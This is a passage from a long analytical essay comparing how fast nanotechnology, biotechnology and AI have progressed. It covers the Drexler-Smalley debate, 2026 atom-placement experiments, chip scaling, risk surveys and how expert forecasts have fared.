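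Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their neighbours. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. Feynman had foreseen the stickiness in 1959. He compared it to a man with molasses all over his hands trying to put down a glass, and he treated it as a problem for designers to solve.

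Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but raised a new objection, that enzymes need water and chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. An assembler that used water could therefore make little of what modern industry needs, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

Drexler rejected both options. His factories would contain no enzymes, and chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Machines would make such reactions more selective by keeping apart molecules that should not react with each other. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment.

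Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler had said that engineers could then change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley answered that he had seen no convincing evidence that more than a very few reactions would be reliable. He also took Drexler's lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow, since engineers may not yet know how to build something that is possible. But his doubt about the number of reliable reactions was fair, and only experiments could resolve it.

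The two may have disagreed less than the letters suggest. In the 1997 interview, Smalley had said that a robot finger with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip could probably do the job.

*The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on the Soft Machines site, makes a different criticism, based on the conditions inside a cell, where random molecular motion, strong surface forces and viscous drag dominate. Cells exploit these conditions with self-assembling parts and molecules that change shape, but small copies of ordinary machines would have to work against them. This is a serious objection to the blood-borne robots that Ray Kurzweil predicted, but a weaker one to a factory that runs cold and in a vacuum.

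### What the 2006 review could and could not predict

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later carried out something close to one. Congress had asked it whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts join up by themselves as water molecules do in a snowflake, was feasible for manufacturing. The council's committee decided to consider machines that build with molecular precision as well.

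The National Research Council concluded that self-assembly could produce materials and devices of moderate complexity, and that industry would probably develop some ability to make patterns with atomic precision. It said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions Drexler's machines could carry out, or their error rate, speed or energy efficiency. Nobody could therefore predict how complex or perfect their products would be, or which line of research was best. The committee did not call the machines impossible, but researchers had tested few of the key ideas, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations.

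The error rate matters most because errors accumulate. If each step fails with probability e and nobody can correct mistakes, the chance of finishing n steps without an error is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% error rate, a 100-step product comes out right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step product about once in 23,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this by removing bad parts along the way.

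### The laboratory record

| Year | Achievement | Size | Speed or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | IBM researchers spell the company's name in xenon atoms on cold nickel | 35 atoms | About 22 hours |
| 2004 | Australian researchers put phosphorus atoms into silicon at chosen sites | Single atoms | Slow and difficult |
| 2006 | DNA origami folds one long strand into a shape with about 200 short ones | About 100 nanometres across | Billions of copies at once, up to about 90% well formed |
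| 2013 | A synthetic molecular machine joins amino acids in a set order | Three amino acids | Hours per bond, with about 10¹⁸ machines working in parallel |
| 2016 | A memory stores each bit in the position of one chlorine atom | 8,000 bits | Stable at −196 °C |
| 2026 | A company bonds pairs of carbon atoms to silicon at chosen sites | 18 atoms | 84–97% success per step |
| 2026 | The same company pulls chosen atoms out of silicon | About 10 atoms | 163 successes in 163 attempts |

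Building with 18 carbon atoms in 2026 was harder than arranging 35 xenon atoms in 1989, so the lower count does not mean the field went backwards. The carbon atoms formed covalent bonds, the strong kind that hold diamond together. The xenon atoms barely stuck to the metal, and a little warmth would have scattered them. On the easier task of arranging weakly held atoms, the record rose from 35 atoms to 8,000 bits in 27 years. That is a logarithmic rate of 0.20 a year, or a doubling every three and a half years, though two experiments are too few to establish a trend.

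Molecular manufacturing requires putting individual atoms where they are wanted and doing so in enormous numbers. The table includes successes of each kind, but nobody has combined them. DNA origami and the molecular machine of 2013 work in enormous numbers, but nobody chooses where each copy goes, and the details of a DNA shape are several nanometres apart, many times the width of an atom. Scanning microscopes put individual atoms where the operator wants them, but handle only one at a time.

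### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closest to the mechanism Drexler described. Its team includes Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler had cited against Smalley. The company reported its results in May 2026 in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues).

The tool is a small cage-shaped molecule that stands on three legs on a silicon surface. It has a pair of carbon atoms at the top, protected by an iodine atom. Above it is a flat silicon chip coated with hydrogen, which is both the microscope's probe and the building site. The researchers use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, exposing two reactive silicon atoms. They then remove the tool's iodine atom, line the tool up with the site and switch off the voltage. They repeatedly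 bring the two surfaces together and separate them, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after each try. When the image changes, the carbon pair has usually moved to the chip.

Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps by placing two pairs side by side and then adding another pair to each. The steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, which multiply to a 70% chance of getting the whole pattern right. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs.

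Preparing the site carefully made a large difference. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. At that success rate, they could seldom aim for a particular arrangement that took more than about five steps.

They also redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms. Replacing the germanium atom below the tip with a carbon atom made the tool hold the carbon pair more tightly, so the silicon came loose instead. This worked in all 163 attempts, some at the −269 °C used in the carbon experiments and 100 at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. In one case, the researchers used the tool to pick up a stray silicon atom, a first step towards correcting errors.

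These results count against Smalley on one important point, because the researchers usually got the reaction they wanted by moving the surfaces straight together and apart, with no enzyme or liquid. The tool did need a carefully designed molecule at its tip, as he had said in 1997. The list of reactions is also still very short: the team can remove hydrogen or silicon, add a carbon pair to silicon, and extend a carbon chain. The results bear on the 2006 review too, because they include measured error rates for a few reactions, though not the speed or energy efficiency of a manufacturing system.

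The company wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents. It keeps the underlying data private, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation of the images. Blue and colleagues do disclose these interests, and computer simulations of the structures match the images well.

### The distance to an assembler

At 93% per step and without error correction, a 100-step structure would be built correctly about once in 900 attempts. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, the company would need to cut its error rate about a hundredfold, from one in 15 to one in 1,400. The resulting structure would contain 2,000 carbon atoms, making it comparable to a medium-sized protein and far smaller than the kilogram-sized products Drexler proposed.

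An assembler in Drexler's sense would position molecules using molecular parts, reload its tools and run many reactions in parallel. Lower error rates alone would not turn the current system into one. Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and the operators then move to a fresh one. A laboratory microscope does the positioning, and it is billions of times larger than what it builds and cannot make its own tools.

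Artificial intelligence might help with the labour. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) describes an AI system developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. Such automation could make microscopes faster and run them around the clock, but it does not by itself add new reactions.

AI has done more for protein design, the route Drexler proposed in 1981. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported using AI to help design enzymes that carry out a multistep reaction. Such enzymes would have been extraordinary in 1981. But each enzyme speeds up a particular kind of reaction among molecules that drift into it, and engineers cannot yet program one to build a new object.

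Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, argues that critics set the standard too high. An assembler doesn't have to be able to make everything, and a factory doesn't have to copy itself, just as a chip plant doesn't make chip plants. A more realistic goal is a family of programmable tools that can make many kinds of atomically precise structures. This is a fair correction to the popular image, but a few promising tools exist so far and no working factory does, even by the narrower standard.

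### Dated predictions

| Prediction | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman, 1959: a working electric motor 1/64 inch on each side, for a $1,000 prize | Soon | Claimed in 1960 |
| Feynman, 1959: a page of a book at 1/25,000 scale, for another $1,000 | Soon | Claimed in 1985 |
| Drexler, 1993: devices of molecular size, with the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket | Around 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
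| Kurzweil, 2003: molecular assembly helps to overcome poverty, pollution and disease | By the 2020s | No such products |
| Kurzweil: nanotechnology arrives before human-level AI | Around 2025 | Missed |
| Foresight Institute post, about 2009: "real AI", then "real nanotech" | About 2019 and 2029 | AI is well ahead; the second date has not come |

In 1993, Drexler told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", a forecast recorded in Elon University's database of predictions. His defenders often say that he set no deadline, and Ventura makes this case by quoting a 1991 book in which Drexler and two co-authors answered the question of timing with "No one knows". A million copies of the fastest supercomputer of mid-1993, which did about 60 billion calculations a second, would have been nearly twice as fast as the world's fastest computer in 2015, which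 filled a large hall.

Kurzweil's forecast of social benefits appeared in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003). Three years of the decade remain, but the laboratory record is 18 atoms, so the forecast would need an extraordinary change to come true. The Foresight Institute post, which dates from about 2009 judging by its mention of the first conference in 1989, has been more accurate about the order of the two technologies.

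Smalley was more careful. When asked in 1997 how long nanotechnology would take to get going, he said there was no sensible way of telling. Drexler ended his open letter with Smalley's own rule that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The first half of the rule fits Drexler well so far. The Ottawa experiments support the second half for individual reactions, but they don't show whether whole factories are possible.

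### Particles and materials

The most widely used recent product of nanotechnology in the broad sense is probably the lipid nanoparticle, a droplet of fat-like molecules roughly 100 nanometres across. It protects fragile RNA in the body and carries it into cells. US regulators approved the first RNA medicine delivered this way in 2018, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 followed in 2020. People have since received billions of doses of these vaccines, each containing trillions of particles.

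Manufacturers get such numbers because the particles assemble themselves when lipids dissolved in alcohol are mixed with RNA dissolved in water. The 2006 review judged this kind of manufacturing feasible. It has little to do with placing molecules one at a time, since no machine positions the molecules, and the particles vary in size.

The rapid spread of the vaccines is weak evidence about nanotechnology's rate of progress, because it happened under the exceptional conditions of a pandemic. The vaccines are also a success for biotechnology, as is the gene editor made for KJ Muldoon, which reached his liver in lipid nanoparticles. Crediting either achievement in full to both fields would count it twice.

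Nanomaterials are harder to rank because they are so varied. Quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, improve the colours of television screens, and manufacturers add carbon nanotubes to battery electrodes to help them conduct electricity. In 1997 Smalley hoped to make the wires of molecular computers from such tubes. They have become useful mostly in bulk, for jobs that don't require placing individual tubes precisely.

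### Whether chips count

Counting chips as nanotechnology changes the ranking more than counting any other product. Transistor prices have fallen at a rate of 0.50 a year, twice the rate for DNA sequencing since 2011, so with chips included, only AI would be clearly ahead of nanotechnology. Without them, nanotechnology would rank last, because prices of bulk materials such as carbon black have declined slowly and molecular manufacturing has no price record.

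The names of chip processes make the progress look even faster. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, but the name refers to a generation of chips, not a measured length. The industry's 2021 roadmap forecast that in chips of about this generation, the closest wires would repeat every 20 nanometres and transistor gates every 45. If the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, each wire is about 10 nanometres wide.

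In 2006 the label was closer to a real dimension. According to the National Research Council, factories using 90-nanometre technology could make wires as narrow as 90 nanometres. Over the next twenty years the number in the label fell 45-fold, a rate of 0.19 a year. The wires narrowed only about ninefold, a rate of 0.11, which halves their width every 6.3 years. The council's review had estimated that industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the width halved every five years. At the actual pace, industry would get there in the mid-2050s instead of the mid-2040s, provided that the wires can keep shrinking until then.

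It is reasonable to count chips as nanotechnology, because they meet the official definition and their designers have to deal with effects that appear only at that scale, such as electrons leaking through very thin insulators. Feynman's original vision for the field also included computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms across. By his figure for the size of an atom, a 10-nanometre wire is 40 atoms wide.

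Some layers in chips may soon be even thinner. *A Carbon Layer Just 0.8 Nanometers Thick Could Help Chips Keep Shrinking* (Jain, 2026) describes an insulating carbon film a few atoms thick that also stops copper from spreading out of the wires. But controlling the thickness of a layer is much easier than drawing a pattern that fine across it, and molecular manufacturing would require both.

The main problem with counting chips as nanotechnology is that their impressive price record stops around 2005, when chip features had only just shrunk below 100 nanometres. By the official definition, nearly all of that progress was in microelectronics. The shrinking of wires since 2006 does count as nanotechnology, and its rate of 0.11 is close to that of solar modules. Measured by area instead of width, the rate doubles to 0.22, which is respectable but not among the fastest.

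Counting chips as nanotechnology also makes the comparison with AI less meaningful, because cheaper computation is one reason AI has improved, and the same advance would raise both fields' scores. A measure of how well people can control matter at small scales should include chips, using figures from after 2005, but a measure of how close molecular manufacturing is should leave them out, because a factory that prints billions of transistors with light still cannot control where each atom goes.

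## What experts have said and how their forecasts fared

Hardly anyone has asked one group of experts how fast AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology are advancing. The closest substitutes are two surveys about danger, from 2008 and 2022. Forecasts of pace are easier to find, but nearly all cover a single field, and most of those scored for accuracy are about AI.

### Two surveys of danger

In July 2008 the participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford received an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median guesses. These are the ones that concern the three fields:

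| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Engineered pandemics ranked first as a cause of a million deaths, while nanotechnology weapons and AI tied for first as causes of extinction. People who attend a conference about catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents. They also left out blank answers, although some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, and counting those as zeros could have lowered the medians.

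The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts recruited through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win prizes for good arguments.

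For the main questions, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12%. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.8%. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all pathogens, natural and engineered, at 0.012%, while the biological-risk experts put it at 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Williams notes that only seven such experts answered that final survey, and that they are unlikely to represent their field because the institute had partly looked for people interested in existential risk.

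Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The institute asked about AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks but not about nanotechnology, which in 2008 had been rated as likely as AI to cause human extinction. Nanotechnology came up only when some teams listed "nanobots" among the ways an AI might kill people. The omission is consistent with nanotechnology's slow progress in the laboratory, but the organisers chose the topics, so it isn't evidence of what the participants thought.

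None of these percentages measures how fast a technology is advancing. The chance of a disaster by 2100 is roughly the chance that the dangerous technology exists in time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes the disaster. A 5% risk could come from a technology that is certain to arrive and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, or from one that has a 10% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of then causing one.

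Beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect judgements of risk. After the tournament, superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found the same pattern in 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. But readers cannot infer how fast a forecaster expects AI to progress from a risk estimate alone.

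### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly once a month. The experts who answered its *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, checked 18 months of forecasts. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines his examples with results from the panel. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists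 of competitive programming problems.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by 2030 | 33% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
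| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast was still far off. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and AI passed the forecast level soon after the survey closed.

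The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2054 date was the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and within 21 months it proved 28 years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was closer but still far off, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

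Forecasts of AI's use were much more accurate than forecasts of its ability. The estimate for work tasks was low by less than a third, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. A review that gave more weight to medicine, law or office work might have found smaller errors.

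Experts have since raised their forecasts, but perhaps not enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

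In the same survey, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before it closed. Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the pace METR measured for its 50% horizon since 2023, so a simple extrapolation gave November 2026. That may have been slightly early, since in late October Todd still considered six hours by the end of the year to be on track. Even so, the trend would have to slow a great deal for the 2030 forecast to be right.

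### Forecasts of AI that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, at which pace a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario is still one of the more accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

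Bolder public claims have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had reached verdicts on five well-known predictions by September and judged four of them wrong. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site covers the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme, so its score is weak evidence about experts in general. The score is also consistent with Todd's suggestion that whatever company leaders promise within six months usually takes six to 18 months. A prediction that misses its deadline can still be more accurate than a cautious forecast that is wrong by decades.

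### What people expected of the genome

Biotechnology has fewer scored forecasts, but several from the time of the first human genome are easy to check. In June 2000, when scientists announced a draft of the sequence, Francis Collins of the US National Institutes of Health told reporters that genetic diagnosis of diseases would come within ten years. He said treatments would begin to appear perhaps five years later, and a complete transformation of medical treatment would follow in 15 or 20 years.

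Ten years later, researchers in Boston tested 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease on data from 19,000 women whom doctors had followed for 12 years. The variants did not help predict who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better. In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick had also predicted gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. The drugs most people took for high blood pressure and depression in 2020 still came from older lines of research. Their forecast for cancer was more accurate, because doctors now choose some treatments, though far from all, by the mutations in a patient's tumour.

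Expectations for DNA sequencing itself were much more accurate than Collins's predictions about cures, which were far too early. In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute, which he then led, set out to cut the cost of a genome to $100,000 in five years and $1,000 in ten. By its own records, the cost passed the first target in 2009 and came close to the second in 2015, about a year late. These were targets backed by research money, so they differ a little from forecasts, but the contrast is what one would expect if trials and biology limit medicine more than sequencing does.

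AI experts now seem to expect a similar delay. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts for American life expectancy, which rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 95 if AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Even the rapid scenario implies a rise of 16 years between 2023 and 2100, only about a quarter more than in the previous 77 years. The panelists specialize in AI, economics and policy, however, and medical researchers might answer differently.

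### Scoring Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil has made dated predictions about AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology for decades. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86%) entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arranged an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He split the chapter into 105 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated more than half of the statements false and only about a quarter true or weakly true, according to the results he published in 2020. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had done better in an earlier exercise of the same kind. The volunteers had to interpret some vague wording, but Kurzweil had to do the same when he assessed his own predictions, and he had more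 reason to be generous.

The chapter contains a prediction for each field. In AI, Kurzweil expected widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test under conditions too loose to satisfy experts. The test requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, and his prediction is close to what happened when a chatbot made headlines in 2014. In biotechnology, he expected life expectancy to exceed 100, but in the United States it was about 79. In nanotechnology, he expected microscopic machines that move under their own control to be entering commercial use, especially in manufacturing, but they were not. Three of 105 statements can only illustrate his record, but they are consistent with his later dates for molecular assembly, which were also far too early.

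### Experts against simple extrapolation

Expert opinion seldom comes with a record that people can check, and where it does, the record can be poor. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. They recommend using expert judgement alongside statistical forecasts.

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it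 still did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well.

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth only on AI. On four questions about AI, including one about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

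A weakness of extrapolation is that the forecast depends on which years the forecaster chooses. Early in 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, and many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. The faster AI trend continued, whereas the rapid fall in DNA sequencing costs had slowed sharply after 2011.

### Why whole groups err in the same direction

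A large survey cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. Farmer and Lafond list common information, herding and vested interest as reasons experts may share a bias. Genome researchers made a shared error when they bet, between 2000 and 2003, on the number of human genes. The bets ranged from about 26,000 to more than 150,000, and every one was higher than the count when the contest closed.

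The choice of forecasters also matters. LEAP has no separate group of biologists or nanotechnologists, and its opinions on medicine come mostly from people outside the field. Specialists in one field can be equally poor judges of another. Most of the biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems until about 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in early 2025.

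A stake in a field can make people's forecasts for it more optimistic. Collins was explaining the value of an expensive project, and AI companies raise money on what their next models might do. But AI researchers, who also have reasons to promote their field, put a Millennium Prize solution three decades away. Forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected when the institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, the company pointed out that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024 while the AI systems kept improving. The objection is reasonable, even though the company would lose business if AI could do the job.

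People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In experiments by the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), people saw a few values of a growing quantity and were asked to extend it. One series, an index of pollution over five years, was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. It grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the value five years later should be about 22,000. In such tasks, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the right answer, which here means less than 2,200. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and the underestimates became worse as the growth rate rose.

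If experts share this bias, they will underestimate the fastest field the most, so their forecasts will understate the gaps between fields. Todd says he made a related mistake by not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

The bias cannot explain every error, though. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus. Prieto (2023) examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. If they had simply underestimated exponential growth, their forecasts for computing power should have been too low as well.

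### Using the errors to compare fields

A field that beats its forecasts is moving faster than people expected, but not necessarily faster than other fields. If experts expect one technology to improve by 5% a year and another by 100%, and both improve by 50%, the first beats its forecast and the second falls short, even though they improved at the same rate. Past forecast errors are therefore useful mainly for correcting today's forecasts.

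Recent forecasts of AI's test results have been too low, while the best-known forecasts of genomic medicine and molecular manufacturing were too early. Correcting for these errors would probably widen AI's lead in new abilities. But the comparison is uneven, because the AI forecasts come mostly from surveys in the past few years and the others come from prominent advocates who wrote decades ago. AI had such advocates too. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A sample of AI forecasts from that period would make the field look disappointing.

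A fair test would require a single panel, with specialists from each field, to forecast dated, measurable results in all three. These could include the length of task an AI system completes, the number of approved gene-editing medicines, and the number of atoms a machine places without an error. Scoring the forecasts after five years would show whether experts understand one field better than another. Ranking the fields would still require a judgment that forecasting skill can't provide, about how many approved medicines represent as much progress as a doubling of task length.

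## Why experts disagree about which field is ahead

Experts rank the three fields differently even when they accept the same figures. New results will settle some of their disagreements but cannot settle those about what to count.

### Ability or effect

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between ability and effect. They write that many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, while other people take only the bottlenecks seriously and treat existing institutions as fixed. The three researchers want to take both seriously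 and are starting an organisation to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that adoption trails invention by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

People who judge progress by ability reach a different conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October to expect rapid, significant change. Introducing the speech in his newsletter (*Import AI 477*), Clark (2026) wrote that the singularity is in its early stages, because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the recent speed-up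 at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anyone who believes that would consider the slow pace of change in hospitals today poor evidence about the 2030s.

Data could settle part of this disagreement. Both camps agree that AI does very well on tasks a computer can check, but they disagree about open-ended work. Kapoor and Narayanan's group had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models, so any change should show up soon. Surveys can also measure how long a new ability takes to reach ordinary users.

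Which field is ahead depends on whether progress is measured by new abilities or by their effects, and no survey can show which measure is better. AI is far ahead in new abilities over the past two years, but biotechnology has had a greater effect on health. It has produced billions of vaccine doses, while rentosertib, the lung drug that AI helped to design, has not yet been approved.

### Which years to compare

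Cotra's argument also depends on a choice of baseline. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if AI's abilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the extra speed plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power. Cotra read an investigation by METR, where she works, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In the same week, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. This is a different claim because its baseline is last year. If work in 2025 was already going 1.5 times as fast as before AI helped, then twice that pace is three times the older one.

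Stanford University's review of emerging technologies takes a much longer view, in which most technologies improve gradually for long periods and then leap. It counts two "AI winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s into the 1990s, when funders and researchers lost their enthusiasm. Anyone ranking the fields in 1980 would have seen AI at the end of its first winter and biotechnology in the early excitement over gene splicing. The reviewers infer that, whatever the headlines suggest, hopes of regular, rapid progress usually go unmet.

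Once two people specify the years they are comparing, they can calculate which measure rose faster. From 2007 to 2011, genome sequencing improved faster than AI training efficiency has over the long run, but it has improved more slowly since. They may still disagree about which years best predict future progress, but forecasters can test this by checking which stretch of history best predicts recent data. In Farmer and Lafond's cost records, long histories give better predictions on average. That is a reason not to rely on one fast year, although a forecast based on a long history would have missed the speed-up in AI since 2024.

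### Who gets the credit

AlphaFold could count as progress in all three fields, because it is an AI program that predicts the structures of proteins, which are biological molecules a few nanometres across.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) rejects the premise of the first claim, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, it began as a marketing term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, whose organisers needed one name for a mix of problems. The term still covers programs for protein shapes, chess, translation and face matching, which have little in common. She writes that grouping them together suggests that one piece of technology can do all of these things. If she is right, success with proteins is not evidence that chatbots will cure diseases, and "AI" cannot be the leading field because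 it is not a single field.

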